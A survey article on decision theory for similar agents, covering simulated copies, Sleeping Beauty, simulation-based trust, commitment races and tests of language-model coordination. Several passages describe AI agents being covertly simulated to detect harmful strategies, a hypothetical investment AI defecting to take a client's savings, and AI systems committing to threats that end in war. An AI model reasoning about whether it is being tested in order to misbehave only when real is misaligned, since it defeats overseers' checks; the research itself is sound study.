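A CDT agent can follow this plan. Its credence that it is one of the three simulations is ¾. A simulated run changes the majority only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The opponent's cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating has an expected gain of 3*p*(1 − *p*) and an expected loss of ¼. These are equal when *p* is 0.91, so an agent that expects its other runs to follow the plan has no reason to depart from it.

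But they are also equal when *p* is about 0.09, which yields 0.96, the worst result of any plan. An agent that expects its other runs to always defect will defect too. CDT therefore permits the best plan but does not require it. Cooper and colleagues work through a more complex example in which CDT also permits both the best plan and the worst.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan is always among those CDT permits if the agent assigns its self-locating credences by a particular rule. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to imperfect predictors and near-copies whose behavior varies smoothly with the agent's plan. If that behavior can change abruptly, no reasonable rule guarantees that CDT permits the best plan.

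### Sleeping Beauty

The rule makes a difference when the number of runs depends on chance. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

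*Halfers* answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because she could be experiencing any of three awakenings, one after heads and two after tails, and has no reason to favor any of them. If she then learns that it is Monday, the thirder's credence in heads rises to 1/2 and the halfer's rises to 2/3, which many people find hard to accept for a fair coin.

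The same problem arises when an opponent sometimes simulates the agent, because the simulated run corresponds to the extra awakening. Suppose the opponent runs the agent and repeats its choice with probability *b*, and otherwise chooses independently. Before the game, cooperating is the better plan if *b* is above ½, which is the usual threshold for partly similar agents.

During the game, a halfer's credence that it is the simulated run is *b*/2. A thirder's is *b*/(1 + *b*), because the expected number of runs is 1 + *b*, of which *b* are simulated. A CDT agent cooperates when this credence is above 1/3. An EDT agent also counts its choice as evidence about the other run, so it cooperates when its credence that the opponent runs a simulation is above 1/2. That credence is *b* for a halfer and 2*b*/(1 + *b*) for a thirder. The table gives the values of *b* above which each kind of agent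 cooperates.

| | CDT | EDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Thirder** | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Halfer** | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A thirder that follows CDT and a halfer that follows EDT both match the best plan, and Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this as the general pattern, to a first approximation. A halfer that follows CDT cooperates too rarely, because it gives too little weight to the possibility that it is the simulated run. A thirder that follows EDT cooperates too readily, because it counts the second run twice, once in its credence and once as something its choice is evidence about.

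Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that in "additive" games a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes the payoff expected beforehand, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. But Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe, even for those who accept CDT. In other games, agents can act strangely for reasons unrelated to their credences, so a bad result doesn't show that the credence was wrong.

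### Choosing without credences

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. If Beauty repeated the experiment many times and always guessed tails, she would be right in half of the experiments but in two-thirds of her awakenings. The usual arguments for assigning probabilities don't determine which frequency she should use. Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* therefore relies only on the agent's preferences and the probabilities that an outside observer would assign.

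Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she considers the highest price *x* that she would want to pay. If she cares about her total winnings, she counts one purchase after heads and two after tails, and expects

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, she expects

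½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and should pay up to 50 pence. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, though they disagree about nothing except what they value. If the average also includes a large population outside the experiment, the highest acceptable price goes back up to almost two-thirds of a pound. Selfish agents may bet either way, depending on which past, future or possible selves they count as themselves.

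In the simulation example, every run wants the real run to do well, so on this approach they all follow the plan that looked best beforehand and cooperate when *b* is above ½. None needs a credence about which run it is. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also argues that AI agents should judge their actions by the payoff expected before the game. One technical advantage of doing so is that an agent doesn't have to form beliefs about being in a situation that its own plan rules out.

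For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong uses *linkings*, which are restrictions on the combinations of choices that two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, two agents in the prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true. If they instead believe they will choose differently, both defect, and their belief is false. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same.

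This is close to Hofstadter's argument and open to the same objection. Armstrong acknowledges that CDT's assumption of independent choices is also self-confirming, since two agents who believe it both defect, as it predicts. Self-confirmation therefore can't show that CDT agents are mistaken. Armstrong presents the general theory as a way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal decision theory.

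### Simulations in markets and investments

A regulator could use an agent's uncertainty about which copy it is to deter harmful behavior. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine automated trading agents that can profit from a strategy that harms the market. The strategy is hard to detect on the real exchange, so the regulator puts copies of the agents in simulated exchanges, where the strategy is easier to detect, and fines them real dollars for using it. Suppose the strategy earns $1,000 on the real exchange and the fine is $10,000. An agent that can't tell the exchanges apart does better to avoid the strategy if it assigns a probability above 1/11 to being in a simulation.

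This works because the regulator has committed to imposing the fine. An opponent in a prisoner's dilemma has made no such commitment, and once it has seen the agent cooperate in a simulation, it does better by defecting. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and then responds optimally to what it sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, so the player would gain nothing by paying to simulate.

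Simulation helps when the simulator would want to cooperate with a trustworthy partner. In the main example, Alice can let a company called Bobble use its AI to manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, which can't tell whether it is in a simulation. In one equilibrium, she simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly, and Bobble makes it defect with probability 7%. Bobble expects $25,000 whether its AI cooperates or defects, since defection brings $150,000 when it succeeds, which happens one time in six. Alice expects $16,250, so both are better off than if she had walked away. The equilibrium in which she walks away still exists.

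In this equilibrium, Alice would simulate just as often if simulation were cheaper. At a cost of $1,000, she would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble, however, would defect only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, then simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In some other games it can hurt both players. In one example, two founders could earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them would then protect their share with a password. If the other founder could simulate the choice of password, they would steal that share, so the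 first founder refuses to start the project and neither earns the 100.

These results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated player can't swap in different code afterwards. They also leave out how the game might look to the simulated player, which Conitzer and Oesterheld describe. Player 1 can give player 2 $10, which triples on the way, and player 2 can then return some of the $30. Suppose player 1 gives only if a simulated player 2 returns $12. If the player 2 who receives the money is real, returning $12 costs it $12. If it is simulated, returning $12 leads player 1 to give the $10, so the real player 2 receives $30 and keeps $18 if it also returns $12. A CDT agent therefore returns the $12 if its credence that it is simulated is above 40%.

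### Recursive joint simulation

In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation, even if both players watch it. Kovarik and colleagues' *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* first describes a device that simulates two agents playing each other and shows the result to the real agents. Agents who see a simulation know that they are real, so they defect. The simulated agents foresee this and defect too.

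The improved device simulates the whole situation, including itself, so the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they choose, and so on down. To keep this from going on forever, each request for a simulation has a small probability, say 1%, of returning nothing. When that happens, the agents at that level choose without seeing anything. The agents one level up see those choices before making their own, and this continues upward until the real agents have seen every simulation. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs.

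The chain of simulations is a repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round, reality is the last, and only the last round counts. No agent knows whether its own round is the last. If the device runs each simulation with probability *p*, the probability that round *k* is the last is *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*). Round *k* has the same weight in an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts *p* times as much as the one before, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

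Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation here. Each agent cooperates unless it has seen someone defect in a simulation. Suppose an agent has seen only cooperation. With probability 1 − *p* it is real, and defecting would gain it 1. With probability *p* it is simulated, and defecting would make every later pair defect, including the real one, lowering the real payoff from 2 to 1. Cooperating is at least as good when *p* is ½ or more, the same condition as in the repeated game. When the device refuses 1% of requests, an agent's credence that it is real is 1%.

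Thirders and most halfers agree on these credences, because an agent never faces the same decision twice without knowing it. Each agent counts the simulations below it before it chooses, and at most one pair in the chain sees any given number. The argument doesn't depend on EDT either, because a simulated choice causally affects what the agents above it do.

The equivalence also means that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as are many unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if they all stand to gain, since each would have to agree to be represented by an agent that the device can simulate. A known limit on the number of simulations would destroy cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who had seen the maximum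 number would know that they were real and defect. Those one level below would expect this and defect too, and so on for every lower level.

The simulations must also be indistinguishable from reality, which is easiest when agents receive very little information. In one of Kovarik and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob authorize a third party to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each submits a program that receives only the amounts from earlier simulations and returns a number. Neither program could determine from this input whether it was being simulated. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, the simulations would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

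### Simulators who may be simulated

An agent that runs simulations may also have reason to wonder whether it is in one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations like ours become able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those able to run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in one. A civilization that decided to run these simulations would have evidence against the first two, and the evidence would be strong if others in its position tend to decide as it does.

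*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) says that if there are 100 computer simulations of you, you should think the odds are 100 to 1 that you are one of them. Kovarik and colleagues make the related point that when someone openly simulates certain AI agents, similar agents have every reason to suspect that they are simulated. An EDT agent that disliked the idea of being simulated might therefore decide not to simulate others. A CDT agent would see no reason to refrain, since its decision can't change whether it is already in a simulation.

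*A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) objects that counting simulated worlds assumes someone runs such simulations. Unless there is clear evidence against it, the hypothesis that nobody does should also get some probability. This is a good objection to people who have never run such a simulation, but running one would provide much of that evidence.

Another objection, based on the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that I can't truthfully say that I am a computer simulation. If I lived in a simulation, my words "computer simulation" would refer to things inside my simulated world, and I would not be one of those. *Anomalous Observers* replies that in some cases simulated and organic people would mean the same thing by the words, and also raises the possibility of copying an organic mind into a computer.

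The counting step also requires that the simulated agents can't tell themselves apart from the simulator. Someone who simulates a simple trading program learns little about their own position, because they can easily tell that they aren't one. It also isn't clear whether two identical runs count as two observers. *Anomalous Observers* assumes they do, while Neal wonders whether a computer that performed every operation twice to catch errors would contain two minds.

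Some people reply that a simulation couldn't be conscious, so they can't be in one. Kovarik and colleagues don't try to settle this for humans, but they see no way for it to work for an AI agent, which receives its whole environment as a stream of bits that a simulator could reproduce. They also think that discovering one was simulated would mean something different for an AI agent than for a human. An AI agent might already know that people run such simulations and learn only that it was in one of them. Humans would have to revise their whole picture of the world and question their estimate of how many simulations there are, since they had based it on what they saw inside one.

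## Similar agents with different interests or roles

Most arguments for cooperating with a similar agent assume a symmetric game, in which it is obvious what "the same choice" means. But agents that reason alike may want different things, own different amounts or need to do different jobs. Armstrong's theory extends to agents that aren't identical, but Armstrong acknowledges that cooperation between them becomes a negotiation over who gets most of the gains. The theory is incomplete until someone adds an agreed way of dividing them. (Fourny's procedure selects an outcome in some asymmetric games, but in others it eliminates every outcome.)

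### Dividing gains without talking

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes three players who reason alike, can't communicate and may send each other cake. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavors equally. If players 1 and 2 value a cake of their less preferred flavor at 1, and player 3 values any cake at 1, their cakes are worth 3, 3 and 1 to them at the start. These values would rise to 5, 4 and 2 if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla. Infinitely many other divisions also make everyone better off, so if player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, it isn't clear how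 much vanilla player 1 should expect in return.

Similar players with different interests or roles can't solve the problem of how to cooperate by each picking the rule that suits them best. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis whose policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If Dennis adopts this policy out of self-interest, that is evidence that a similar player, Dana, will adopt one that makes an exception for Dana.

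The players need to arrive at the same standard of fairness, and more than one is available. Suppose Ada and Bea can share 100 hours on a machine. Ada could use all 100 hours, but Bea could use only 50, and each hour a player can use is worth 1 to her. Each submits a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to 100 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

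The *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes the product of the players' gains. If Ada gets *x* hours, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is highest at 50, so each gets 50. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each player the same fraction *f* of the most they could have gained, which is 100 hours for Ada and 50 for Bea. Since 100*f* + 50*f* = 100, *f* is 2/3, so Ada gets 66⅔ hours and Bea gets 33⅓.

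Under the Nash solution, Bea's limit makes no difference because it only rules out divisions that the two wouldn't have chosen anyway. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ada gets more because she had more to gain. But if Ada uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and claims 66⅔ hours, while Bea uses the Nash solution and claims 50, the total is over 100 and they both get nothing. They could use different rules even if they reason alike, since they might share a tendency to prefer whichever rule favors themselves.

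Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the better candidate for a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out to people trying to coordinate without communicating, because plausible principles support it and economists have already found it, which suggests that others would too. Treutlein presents this as a judgment about psychology, not a proven result.

### Cooperation with agents one never meets

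Oesterheld's main proposal concerns agents that can never interact. The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilizations too far apart to affect each other. Some of their members presumably make decisions as we do but have different values, and some care about what happens in places they will never see. Oesterheld argues that we should promote the values of such agents wherever this requires little sacrifice, because our doing so is evidence that they are doing the same for ours.

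In one example, a person who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. They can do 1 unit of good by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who values art lives among plenty of art and much suffering. If both will make the same choice between serving their own values and serving the other's, both do better by serving the other's.

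Agents can have reason to cooperate even when those they help can't return the favor. In Oesterheld's *donation ladder*, players in a long line each choose between taking $2 and giving $5 to the next player, without knowing their own position. Nobody can repay the player before them, so a CDT agent would have no reason to give even if the game were repeated. But a player who expects the others to make the same choice will get $2 by taking and probably $5 by giving. This reasoning may fail if the players know their positions. The first player can't receive a gift and so takes the $2, which gives the second player less reason to expect one, and so on down the line.

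Treutlein models the proposal as a bargaining problem. In the simplest example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so when either of them spends *x* units on his goals, he gains √(2*x*). If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84.

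Alice and Bob avoid waste by spending equal amounts on Bob's goals. If Alice spent 0.5 units on them and Bob spent 4.5, Bob would get 1 + 3 = 4 from a total of 5 units. If each spent 2, he would get 2 + 2 = 4 from only 4 units, which leaves an extra unit for Alice. Treutlein proves a general version of this. If the trade-offs between players' gains vary smoothly, then unless all the cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values, some of them could gain without anyone losing. Oesterheld described setting the weights by scaling each agent's values to have equal variance as promising, but Treutlein gives an example in which this leaves one player worse off than no compromise would.

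The gains also depend on how common the other agents are. Suppose there are two kinds of agent with different goals, and each agent has one unit to spend. A goal benefits by the square root of whatever an agent spends on it. Each agent believes that a fraction *p* of the others are of the other kind. If every agent spends a share *s* on the other kind's goals, each kind expects an average benefit of

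(1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*) + *p*√*s*.

| Belief in the other kind (*p*) | Best share to spend on its goals | Gain over spending nothing on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gain shrinks roughly with the square of *p*, because partners are rarer and each gives less. Armstrong had earlier called this the "double decrease". In Treutlein's model, the gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

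### Is the correlation strong enough?

Oesterheld accepts that 99.99% of agents may be uncorrelated with us on this choice, but relies on the large number that remain. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million.

An agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that other agents who share its values will cooperate too, and their sacrifices set back those values. This matters even when there are so many agents that its own sacrifice is negligible. Suppose that agents who share its values are as common as those who don't, and that its cooperation is evidence of 10 percentage points more cooperation in the first group and 1 point more in the second. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if helping benefits others more than ten times as much as it sets back the helper, however many agents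 there are. Treutlein's model allows for beliefs like these.

Oesterheld considers the worry that our decisions are correlated only with those of near-copies, who mostly share our values. He replies that a method of making decisions is compatible with almost any values. This shows that correlation with agents who have very different values is possible, but not how strong it is compared with correlation among agents who want the same things.

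Some agents might even tend to do the opposite of what we do. But this can't be the general pattern, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match.

Treutlein also doubts that an agent can first work out what its choice is evidence of and then choose. The other agent is trying to do the same in a similar but not identical situation, so each one's conclusion may depend on the other's. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this problem with his doubts that the proposal has practical implications for humans.

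Even if the agents agree on a division, some of them might do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein shows that this can happen under the Nash solution. Such a group can also leave the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### Copies that need to do different things

Two copies want the same division of labor but may be unable to carry it out. A deterministic program that receives the same input twice assigns itself the same role both times. Copies can take different roles only by randomizing or by receiving different information.

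Oesterheld uses a variation on Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma to show how much labels can help players coordinate. Twenty people receive letters, and if exactly five reply, each of those five wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins. If the players can only randomize, each should reply with probability ¼, and the chance that exactly five do so is about 20%. If each letter instead has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, the players can all decide before looking that numbers 1 to 5 will reply. Five people are then certain to win, and each player's chance of winning rises from 5% to 25%. Nobody has a reason to break the rule after looking, because a sixth reply would cancel the prize.

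The players still have to choose the same five numbers. Exact copies could use any set, while less similar players would need one that stands out, such as 1 to 5.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are better at matching each other than at differing. They put 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color, to 301 people in the United States and to 16 models. One set of instructions asked only for a valid answer, another rewarded giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third rewarded giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set. The table shows how often two people, or two runs of the same model, gave the same answer.

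| Instructions | People | Copies of a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Shared habits explain only part of the models' agreement. They answered "1" 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match a partner. When the goal was to differ, they tried to, and often explained in their written reasoning why they should choose something obscure. But copies often chose the same obscure answer. Agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which hardly responded to the change in instructions.

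Comparing copies of one model with pairs of different people exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern also held, more weakly, for pairs of different models. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, helped models differ but made them worse at matching. They also differed more often when told to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Telling them the partner was an identical copy changed what they wrote about the partner but had little effect on their success. The answers date from November 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

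Agents can do worse when they make the same choice. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI agents to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can focus on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents focus on different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If they focus on the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and the figure falls to 69%.

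In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested similar abilities by running about 53,000 one-shot games with explicit payoffs. Each of 13 models played copies of itself without communicating. Each model knew that its counterparts were running the same model, and in the two-player games its instructions were to maximize its own reward. The scoring scale ran from −1, the worst possible joint result, to 1, the best. A score of 0 meant the players did as well together as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

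In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven game types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the others, including the prisoner's dilemma. The other 11 models were smaller, and most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Several scored below −0.5 in games that required the players to choose different actions but scored above zero in games that required the same action.

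Sinishaw and colleagues explain these failures by saying that shared identity gives copies no way to take different roles. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in those games, and two copies with exactly the same input would be very unlikely to do so well. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used these labels, or some other difference between the players' positions, to choose different roles.

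The smaller models also played in two teams of two or three agents each. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of them scored below 0 in most types of game. The researchers didn't test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost, so these results don't show how well such models would divide work among several copies.

### Races to commit

In games where the players want different outcomes, being predictable can be a weakness. Consider chicken with these payoffs, the agent's own first:

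| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver now gets 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so they swerve, and the driver without a steering wheel gets 3. Anyone who can predict that a driver will give in like this has a reason to commit first.

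Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats they expect to work, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats came about, though concern for reputation can restrain them. Two such agents may race to commit first.

The race can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if both drivers try to commit first, they have a 30% chance of committing simultaneously and crashing. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win. If the other driver races, racing is worth 0.7 × (3 + 1)/2 = 1.4 and waiting 1. If the other driver waits, racing is worth 3 and waiting 2. Racing is better in both cases, although both drivers would get 2 if neither raced. Exact copies that follow EDT would both wait, but drivers who are less alike might not.

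In Kokotajlo's account, an agent commits first if it makes its commitments before learning about the other's, even if the other committed at an earlier time. Agents that can rewrite themselves also have a reason to become *updateless*, which means following the plan that looked best before they learned certain facts, and is like making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless early may not have thought through the consequences, but if it keeps thinking instead, it may discover others' commitments and give in to them.

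One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the danger. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit starts early, when agents may not yet be wise enough to resist it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on preventing them.

### Refusing threats and its costs

A driver could have a known policy of going straight against anyone who has committed to going straight. An opponent who understands this policy gains nothing by committing, since they would get 0 instead of 2. But some opponents may have committed already or may not know about the policy. If they make up a fraction *q* of all opponents and the rest swerve, refusing to yield earns 2(1 − *q*) on average, whereas always yielding earns 1 if every opponent takes advantage of it. Refusing is therefore better when *q* is below ½, but it leads to some crashes.

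Refusal also requires a shared idea of what counts as a threat. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems commit to punishing bullies. One treats any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war. Ada and Bea could have the same conflict if Ada refuses to accept less than 66⅔ hours and Bea refuses to accept less than 50.

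Refusing only some of the time does less damage. If Ada demands 66⅔ hours, Bea can accept with a probability slightly below ¾. Ada then expects slightly less than the 50 hours that Bea considers fair, so Ada gains nothing by demanding more. Deterring Ada this way lowers Bea's own expected share to about 25 hours, from the 33⅓ she would get by giving in.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. This prevents the agent from giving in to a commitment it hasn't seen, but also from avoiding a conflict with that commitment. The post's author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal keeps a small conflict between commitments from escalating into disaster.

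Drivers can also make their commitments conditional, as FairBot does in the prisoner's dilemma. A program could swerve if it can prove that the other program will swerve, and otherwise go straight. Two such programs would both swerve and get 2 each. But each needs to read the other's code, and either would still crash into an opponent who had committed unconditionally to going straight. A driver could also commit to going straight unless the other's program *always* swerves, so drivers might end up racing to set the conditions.

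Threats can distort negotiated divisions too, because the Nash solution depends on what each player would do without an agreement. Treutlein shows that if players choose these fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions, the resulting division can be worse than a Nash equilibrium. Distant agents can't make explicit threats, but Treutlein doesn't rule out that threats could still matter to them.

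### Mistaking another agent for a similar one

An agent can also lose because its own prediction is wrong. If an EDT agent mistakes a defector for a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates and gets 0, while its opponent gets 3. This can happen even without deception, since the opponent might share the agent's training and most of its opinions but follow CDT. Armstrong considers it foolish to cooperate with a CDT agent in such situations because the CDT agent won't cooperate in return. Oesterheld similarly notes that when people cooperate for superrational reasons, their choice tells them nothing about people who reject those reasons.

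Cooperating is sometimes worth the risk that an apparent copy is not a real one. If a fraction *r* of the opponents that seem like copies are copies and the rest always defect, *r* acts as the similarity value *b*, so the agent should cooperate when *r* is above ½.

That fraction may change. If players meet at random and the real copies cooperate, a copy earns 2*r* on average and an impostor earns 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, which is always 1 more. If the more successful type becomes more common, *r* will keep falling until it reaches ½, where the copies no longer gain by cooperating.

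An agent can protect itself from impostors by requiring better evidence, such as the opponent's source code. But a test strict enough to exclude every impostor would probably also exclude some agents that would have made the same choice, as CliqueBot's test does.

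## How people and language models treat an opponent like themselves

To learn whether players treat their own choices as evidence of what the opponent will choose, experimenters have to change what players know about the opponent and see whether their choices change too. Counting how many players cooperate isn't enough, because they may cooperate for other reasons.

### People

In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer, each supposedly against a different person. Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. The students sometimes learned the other player's move before choosing their own.

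| What the student knew | Rate of cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

The first two rates add up to 19%. So in at least 18% of cases, a student cooperated without knowing the other player's move but defected after learning it, whether that move was to cooperate or to defect.

An EDT player could cooperate when they don't know the other player's move and defect when they do. Until they learn the move, their own choice is evidence about it, and with these payoffs cooperating is better if the two have more than a 57% chance of choosing alike. Once they know the move, their choice is no longer evidence about it, and defecting has the higher payoff.

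Fairness explains the results less well. Students who wanted to repay cooperation had the most reason to cooperate when they knew the other player had, but only 16% did so in that case. Fairness could still explain why students cooperated more with a known cooperator than with a known defector. Confusion is harder to rule out, because thinking through two possibilities takes more effort than one, and students who gave up and guessed would have cooperated half the time.

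Shafir and Tversky also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program had predicted their choice, and 65% took only one box. The students had no other player to be fair to, and choosing at random would have produced about 50%. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome they know is already settled.

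The effect isn't always so clear. In a similar experiment by Li and Taplin (2002), the three cooperation rates were 17%, 34% and 40%. Cooperation was still highest when the opponent's move was unknown, but these rates could have occurred even if nobody changed their choice in the way Shafir and Tversky described.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, found people choosing acts because they would be good news. Participants held an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could stand it. The experimenters then told them that there are two types of heart, one associated with a longer life, and that exercise affects cold tolerance differently in each type. After exercising, participants repeated the test. Most changed how long they lasted in the direction that indicated a longer life, though few admitted trying to. Enduring cold water can't change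 a person's type of heart, so they were behaving like an EDT agent that refrains from smoking in the lesion problem.

In a second experiment, participants imagined supporting a party in an election. They were more willing to vote if they believed the result depended on turnout among the parties' supporters than if they believed it depended on unaligned voters. A single vote had the same effect either way, but in the first case it was also a sign that like-minded people would vote.

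The psychologist Joachim Krueger explains cooperation by *social projection*, people's tendency to expect others to act as they do. In *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012) argue that a selfish player who projects strongly enough will prefer to cooperate. Cooperators typically expect much more cooperation than defectors do, but this doesn't show that projection makes them cooperate. Some people may expect cooperation first and want to return it, while others may decide first and then assume that most people are like them.

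Ilan Fischer (2009) proposed in *Friend or Foe* that people cooperate when they think they are similar enough to their opponent, meaning that the chance of both choosing alike is above a threshold set by the payoffs (75% for the standard payoffs). In experiments that supported the theory, changing how similar people thought they were to their opponent changed how much they cooperated.

But people may simply be kinder to those who resemble them. In a 2004 experiment by Burger and colleagues, people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday. Changing the payoffs doesn't separate the two explanations well, because an altruist also cooperates more readily when cooperation does the other player more good. Revealing the other player's move separates them better, because an altruist still has a reason to cooperate and an EDT player doesn't. Shafir and Tversky's results are therefore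 the best evidence that some people treat their own choices as evidence, although confusion could explain part of the effect.

### Language models in a single round

Recent language models cooperate less than Shafir and Tversky's students did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CoopEval to compare methods for getting language models to cooperate. They found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. They also cite findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less.

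This doesn't show that the models reject EDT, because an EDT agent with no reason to think its opponent resembles it should also defect. To test whether models treat their own choices as evidence about the opponent's choice, researchers have to give them evidence that the opponent is similar.

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models treat an opponent with a stated similarity to them. They gave each model the standard payoffs, instructed it to maximize its own points, and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They added that both agents had this information and that each was independently trying to maximize its own total. The model reasoned in writing, then gave a probability for each action. The researchers repeated the test ten times at each percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

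With no mention of similarity, every model except the much older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows the results as the score rose.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps abruptly to 100% at a score between 60% and 80% |
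| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs over several scores, reaching 100% between 60% and 80% |
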